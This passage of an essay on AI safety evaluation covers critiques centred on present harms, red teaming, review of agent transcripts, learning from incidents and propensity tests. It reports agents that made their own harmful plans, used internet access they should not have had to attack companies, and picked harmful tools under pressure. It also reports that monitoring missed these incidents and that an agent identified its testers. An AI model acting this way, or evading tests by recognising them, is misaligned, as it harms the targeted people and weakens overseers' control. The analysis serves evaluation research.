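In its newer call, Coefficient Giving also invited work on the science of evaluation and on giving independent testers better access to models. These projects could be especially valuable because a better way to measure construct validity or detect cheating would help with every domain, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

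### The objection from present harms

Some researchers object to organising tests around possible catastrophes at all. They argue that this approach neglects harms already happening, such as discrimination, fraud and false information, and focuses on the model instead of the setting in which people use it.

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed evaluating AI at three levels: what a system can do, what happens when people interact with it, and how it affects society. They found that most existing evaluations were at the first level. For a chatbot that gives medical advice, a capability test could measure how often its answers are correct. Testers would have to study patients to learn whether they act on wrong answers, and clinics to learn whether fewer people see a doctor.

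Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that the danger depends on information the model does not have, such as whether a user will send a persuasive email to customers or to scam victims. They conclude that the main defences should often be outside the model, for example in email filters.

Harm far short of a catastrophe can still matter a great deal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state benefits, were down for days after an AI-powered hack. This would not come close to OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but it could be very serious for someone waiting for a payment.

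The main reply is that society cannot wait for clear evidence of a severe harm before preparing for it, because the first clear evidence might be the catastrophe itself. Good tests and safeguards also take time to build. The Zero Energy test took five months. AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, but GPT-6.2 Astra did, in 5 hours and 18 minutes on its fastest run. If AISI had started building the test only after a model had attacked a hardened company, it would have been months too late.

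This reply justifies starting early on severe dangers, but it does not justify ignoring other harms. It also does not answer the criticism about settings, which applies to catastrophes too. The Anthropic incidents depended on an internet connection that should not have been there and on companies with weak passwords. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the attacks.

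The model mattered as well as the setting. Anthropic's internal research model stopped when it identified its target as real, while Opus 4.7 did not. Developers therefore need to test both the model and the conditions in which people use it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument works best for misuse, where the model has no access to the user's purpose. It is less convincing when the agent comes up with the harmful plan, because the model then has much of the relevant information.

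### How testers could close the gaps

Open-ended red teaming is the most direct way to look for dangers that are not on any list. Developers have made few firm commitments to it, as SaferAI's low scores indicate. Its main weakness is that testers who find nothing cannot easily tell whether no danger exists or they looked in the wrong places.

Developers could also learn much more from the tests they already run by reading the records of what agents did. Anthropic found its three incidents within a day of starting its review, in runs that it had already scored. No person could read 141,006 transcripts, so automated tools have to select the suspicious ones for experts to examine. These tools work best when investigators know what they are looking for. Anthropic searched for unexpected internet access, which might have missed an agent that gave its user false information.

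Publishing the reasons for leaving a danger out would let outsiders challenge them. Those reasons can also go out of date. AISI had judged that the benefits of giving agents internet access outweighed the risks for earlier generations of models, and later admitted that it had been too slow to revisit this judgement. A developer could avoid the same mistake by stating what would change its decision. For example, a developer that leaves out self-replication because models cannot yet obtain computing power on their own should name a test of that ability and repeat it with each new model.

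Incidents can lead to better tests quickly. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July 2026, and Anthropic began its review two days later. AISI discovered its own incident on 28 July and published results from a simulation of similar attacks by the end of September. AISI now plans live monitoring, tighter controls on internet access, and checks that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

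Learning from incidents takes little effort and gives testers realistic scenarios, but someone has to notice the incident first. In July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its systems, but the evaluation itself had triggered no alarm. Testers also learn only about kinds of failure that have already happened. This helps with harms that start small, but much less with a weapon that could cause a pandemic the first time someone used it. AISI acknowledges that detecting entirely new failures remains an unsolved problem.

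Propensity tests measure what an agent will do when it has a choice. When Sehwag and colleagues gave agents a safe tool that kept failing and a harmful alternative, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the harmful one 79% of the time under pressure. OpenAI's o4-mini did so 15.8% of the time when the harmful tool had an alarming name, but 59.3% of the time when it had an innocent one. The tool did the same thing and carried the same warnings about its consequences in both cases.

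The second result suggests that some models react to alarming words more than to the consequences of an action. The models in the study are now old, but the method could work just as well on newer ones. Sehwag and colleagues simulated the dangerous abilities with ready-made tools, so a model needed no special skill to choose the harmful option. The study therefore measures inclination separately from skill, unlike AISI's count of completed supply-chain attacks.

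But these propensity tests have some of the same gaps as capability tests. Three of the four domains are the usual cyber, biological and chemical ones, and the agent can choose only between tools that the researchers thought of. The agents in July came up with their own harmful plans. AISI's simulation gave agents much more freedom. A developer could use both approaches, with controlled choices to compare models and open simulations to look for unexpected behaviour.

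Both approaches become less reliable if models can tell they are being tested. AISI considers this the main limitation of its supply-chain results. In an earlier experiment, AISI put an agent in an isolated environment and tried to hide where it was. The agent still identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.
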